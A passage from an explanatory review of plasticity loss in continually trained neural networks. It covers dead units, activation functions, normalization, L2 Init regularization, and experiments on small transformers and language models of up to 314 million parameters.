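ReLU did much worse than kunekune everywhere, which fits the view that lost slope causes much of the damage. But ELU came last on random labels and first in the convolutional network. Random labels make a network repeatedly reverse its old answers, which may push preactivations so low that an ELU's slope vanishes. With real classes, preactivations may stay in the range where an ELU still has plenty of slope.

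On Continual ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.001, kunekune took networks from 28.2 points behind networks trained from scratch to 2.1 points ahead. On Permuted MNIST, it reduced the gap from 8.1 to 2.0 points, but all ten networks still did worse than fresh ones. None of the ten had dead units, so dead units can't explain the remaining gap. Networks using kunekune also learn quickly from random weights, so their high accuracy isn't due to preserved plasticity alone.

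Kunekune's distinguishing feature, its adaptive scale, may matter less than it seems. On the real classes, functions that adapt their scale to the preactivations beat one with a fixed scale by about 5 to 6 points. But freezing the scale after the first task worked slightly better than adapting it throughout, so a suitable scale at the start was enough on that sequence.

### Keeping preactivations within range

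For each input, layer normalization subtracts the mean preactivation of the layer's units, divides by their standard deviation, and then usually applies a learned scale and shift to each unit. Suppose four ReLUs have preactivations of −1, −3, −5 and −7, so that all four would output zero. Their mean is −4 and their standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized values are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which makes the first two units active.

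Without a learned shift, layer normalization keeps at least one unit in the layer active on each input, unless all the preactivations are equal, because some must be above their mean. But a unit is still dead if its preactivation is below the layer's mean on every input. Batch normalization normalizes each unit separately over a batch of inputs, so without a learned shift, every unit whose preactivation varies across the batch is active on part of it. With either method, a learned shift that becomes negative enough can make a unit inactive on every input.

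Weight decay limits how far a unit's preactivations can fall below zero, but it can't reactivate a dead unit by itself, because it shrinks preactivations without changing their sign.

Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, proposed L2 Init, which pulls every weight toward its initial value. The network minimizes

L(θ) + λ × |θ − θ₀|²

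where L is the ordinary loss, θ contains the current weights and biases, θ₀ contains their initial values, and λ sets the strength of the pull. A live unit balances this pull against what the task requires. A dead unit gets no gradient from the task, so only the pull remains and the unit returns to its starting point.

In the first worked example, a single large step silenced a unit, leaving it with weights of (−1.75, −0.25) and a bias of −1.5. Its initial weights were (0.5, 0.5) and its initial bias was 0. The table shows the unit's preactivation on the input (1, 1) as weight decay pulls the weights and bias toward zero or L2 Init pulls them toward their initial values.

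| Distance covered | Weight decay | L2 Init |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 50% | −1.75 | −1.25 |
| 80% | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

L2 Init revives the unit before its weights have returned all the way to their initial values. With Adam, this can happen quickly even if the penalty coefficient λ is small, because Adam also rescales the gradient of the penalty. If a unit's only gradient comes from the penalty, its weights change by close to the full learning rate at each step.

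Dead-unit counts from Nakatsuka and Kubo's networks fit this account. After 500 tasks of Permuted MNIST, 7.2% of units in the first hidden layer and 1.5% in the second were dead with L2 Init, far fewer than with ordinary L2 regularization. But the two networks' leads over freshly initialized networks differed by less than half a point. Reviving units therefore can't be the main reason these penalties worked on that sequence. Both penalties also limit weight growth.

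Kumar and colleagues found that L2 Init, which pulls weights toward their starting values, preserved plasticity more consistently across five task sequences than the other methods they tried. It also kept the features more varied than ordinary L2 regularization did. Pulling toward a different set of random weights worked less well.

### Conflicting results for layer normalization

In 2024, Lyle and colleagues reported that combining layer normalization with weight decay almost eliminated loss of plasticity on a range of artificial tasks. The combination also improved results in Atari games and on datasets that change naturally over time. Layer normalization alone reduced the harm from large regression targets but didn't eliminate it.

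With the learning rates chosen by tuning, Nakatsuka and Kubo's layer-normalized networks, by contrast, ended up 17.1 points behind fresh networks on Continual ImageNet and 10.5 points behind on Permuted MNIST. Nakatsuka and Kubo write that they haven't examined why their results differ from earlier reports that normalization helps.

One likely reason is that these networks had no weight decay. Without it, growing weights can slow the learning of a normalized network. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that L2 Init raised late accuracy in a small residual network with batch normalization, which fits this explanation.

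Preactivations can also keep drifting downward despite normalization. At a learning rate of 0.001 on Continual ImageNet, 83.5% of the units in the layer-normalized network's last hidden layer were dead, and the gap was 17.8 points. Subtracting the average from the inputs and the hidden outputs reduced the gap to 1.3 points, which was no longer a clear loss. Fixing the biases and shifts at zero as well left no dead units in that layer and a gap of 0.7 points. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the same treatment reduced the gap from 16.8 to 4.0 points.

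On Permuted MNIST, centring left a gap of 8.8 points, so something else must have caused most of the loss there. Weight growth is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested it in these networks.

Differences in measurement may add to the disagreement. Lyle and colleagues define plasticity as the ability to reduce the training loss, whereas Nakatsuka and Kubo's online accuracy also penalizes a slow start. A fresh network with layer normalization may also be a stronger baseline. On Permuted MNIST, the normalized network was more accurate on average than the unnormalized one, even though it trailed its own fresh counterpart by a wider margin. A stronger baseline can't explain the result on Continual ImageNet, where the normalized network was also less accurate overall.

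Nakatsuka and Kubo tested normalization in only one position, between the weighted sum and the activation function. Adding weight decay to the same networks on the same tasks would be the most informative next test.

### Small transformers

Some older language models use ReLUs and have many dead units, but most current ones use smooth or gated units. Neither type has the ReLU's exact zeros, but both can come close to them. A gated unit, for example, multiplies a smooth function of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. If the first sum is far below zero, the function's value and slope are both close to zero, so both sums get almost no gradient.

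In transformers, some of the damage may occur in parts that ReLU networks lack. Nakatsuka and Kubo tested whether their explanation for unit death also applies to four small models.

The first was an image transformer with two blocks and no layer normalization. All five training runs lost plasticity, but the predicted role of the inputs appeared in only one, and the predicted roles of earlier layers and growing preactivations appeared in none. At task 30, resetting only the output layer to zero restored learning. From task 60 on, no change to the output layer or the last feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer block with ordinary hidden units) restored learning in all five runs.

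In the two-block model, the number of dead units in the last feed-forward layer didn't indicate how badly learning had slowed. By contrast, *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that deeper layers of a 12-block vision transformer lost more of their ability to learn, and attributed this to a collapse of the feed-forward layers. The models differ in depth and design, so both findings may be right.

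The whole explanation, from the influence of the old labels to the loss of slope, also held in a two-block character-level transformer with layer normalization. The third model, a four-layer language model, learned a series of languages. After 24 tasks, its loss on a new language was 0.074 higher than a fresh model's.

In this model, the remedies that worked acted on the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token. The model used the same table to read tokens and to predict them. When the language changes, many old tokens are never the correct answer, so every update lowers their predicted probability. The gradients are tiny, but Adam turns them into steps of nearly full size. A version of Adam that scales its steps equally for all tokens reduced the gap from 0.074 to 0.025. Nakatsuka and Kubo don't claim that the loss originates in the embeddings, which contain almost three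 quarters of the weights in a model this small.

The fourth model had the body of Pythia-14m, a small public language model, with 1.19 million parameters outside the embeddings. In all five runs, after training on the sequence of languages, it learned the new language better than a fresh model did.

### Language models with up to 314 million parameters

In the largest direct test so far, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained eight transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026). All eight used GELUs, layer normalization and a weight decay of 0.1, so they had the combination that worked for Lyle and colleagues.

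The experimenters trained the models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They reset Adam's averages at every change of language, so averages left over from the previous language can't explain the results.

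Training on other languages at first helped the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to get worse at it. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of language tasks T before the decline begins in a model with P parameters:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

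Doubling the size of a model multiplies this number by about 1.8, so larger models decline later, but with diminishing returns. The formula predicts a decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiment had 314 million parameters.

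These results are consistent with earlier work by Springer and colleagues (2025), which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite. In that work, models with 1 billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion. But the training didn't switch between languages, and fine-tuning performance is a different measure.

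The experiment compares each model with its own earlier state, not with a fresh model. A model may therefore get worse at learning Vietnamese and still learn it faster than one that starts from random weights. This could reconcile the decline with the Pythia-14m result, where the trained model stayed ahead of a fresh one. The changes were also small; the 314-million-parameter model, for instance, improved by a little over 1.5% before it began to decline. Repeated text may have contributed to the decline in the longest runs, because 48 cycles draw 240 billion tokens per language from a pool of 100 billion.

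The fraction of dormant units didn't track the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant at a threshold of 0.01, and in the 106-million-parameter model, nearly 80% of one layer did. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity of the three, the dormant fraction stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. The dormant units may also have kept receiving some gradient, because they are GELUs.

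Other measures didn't consistently track the decline in learning either. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank between the 8th and 20th cycles, as learning deteriorated. Some attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, came to spread their attention almost evenly or to focus on very few tokens, but these changes didn't consistently follow the decline.

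The decline also occurs without abrupt switches. The three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also got worse at learning Vietnamese. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* argues that tests with sudden changes may exaggerate the problem, and cites the slow evolution of human language as an example of realistic change. Results from the 27-million-parameter model support the idea that switches make the decline worse. It fell below its first measurement after 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated, and after 475 billion when they were mixed.

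Stronger weight decay may help networks keep learning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), which found that raising weight decay makes language models more plastic, even though it increases pretraining loss. Choosing the weight decay that gives the lowest pretraining loss may therefore produce a model that adapts less well later.

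There is no direct evidence on whether inactive units impair later learning in models with billions of parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured dormancy but didn't revive any units, and they used plain GELUs, so their results provide little evidence about gated units. A useful experiment would be to make two copies of a large model late in training, revive the dormant units in one, and train both copies and a newly initialized model on a new language.
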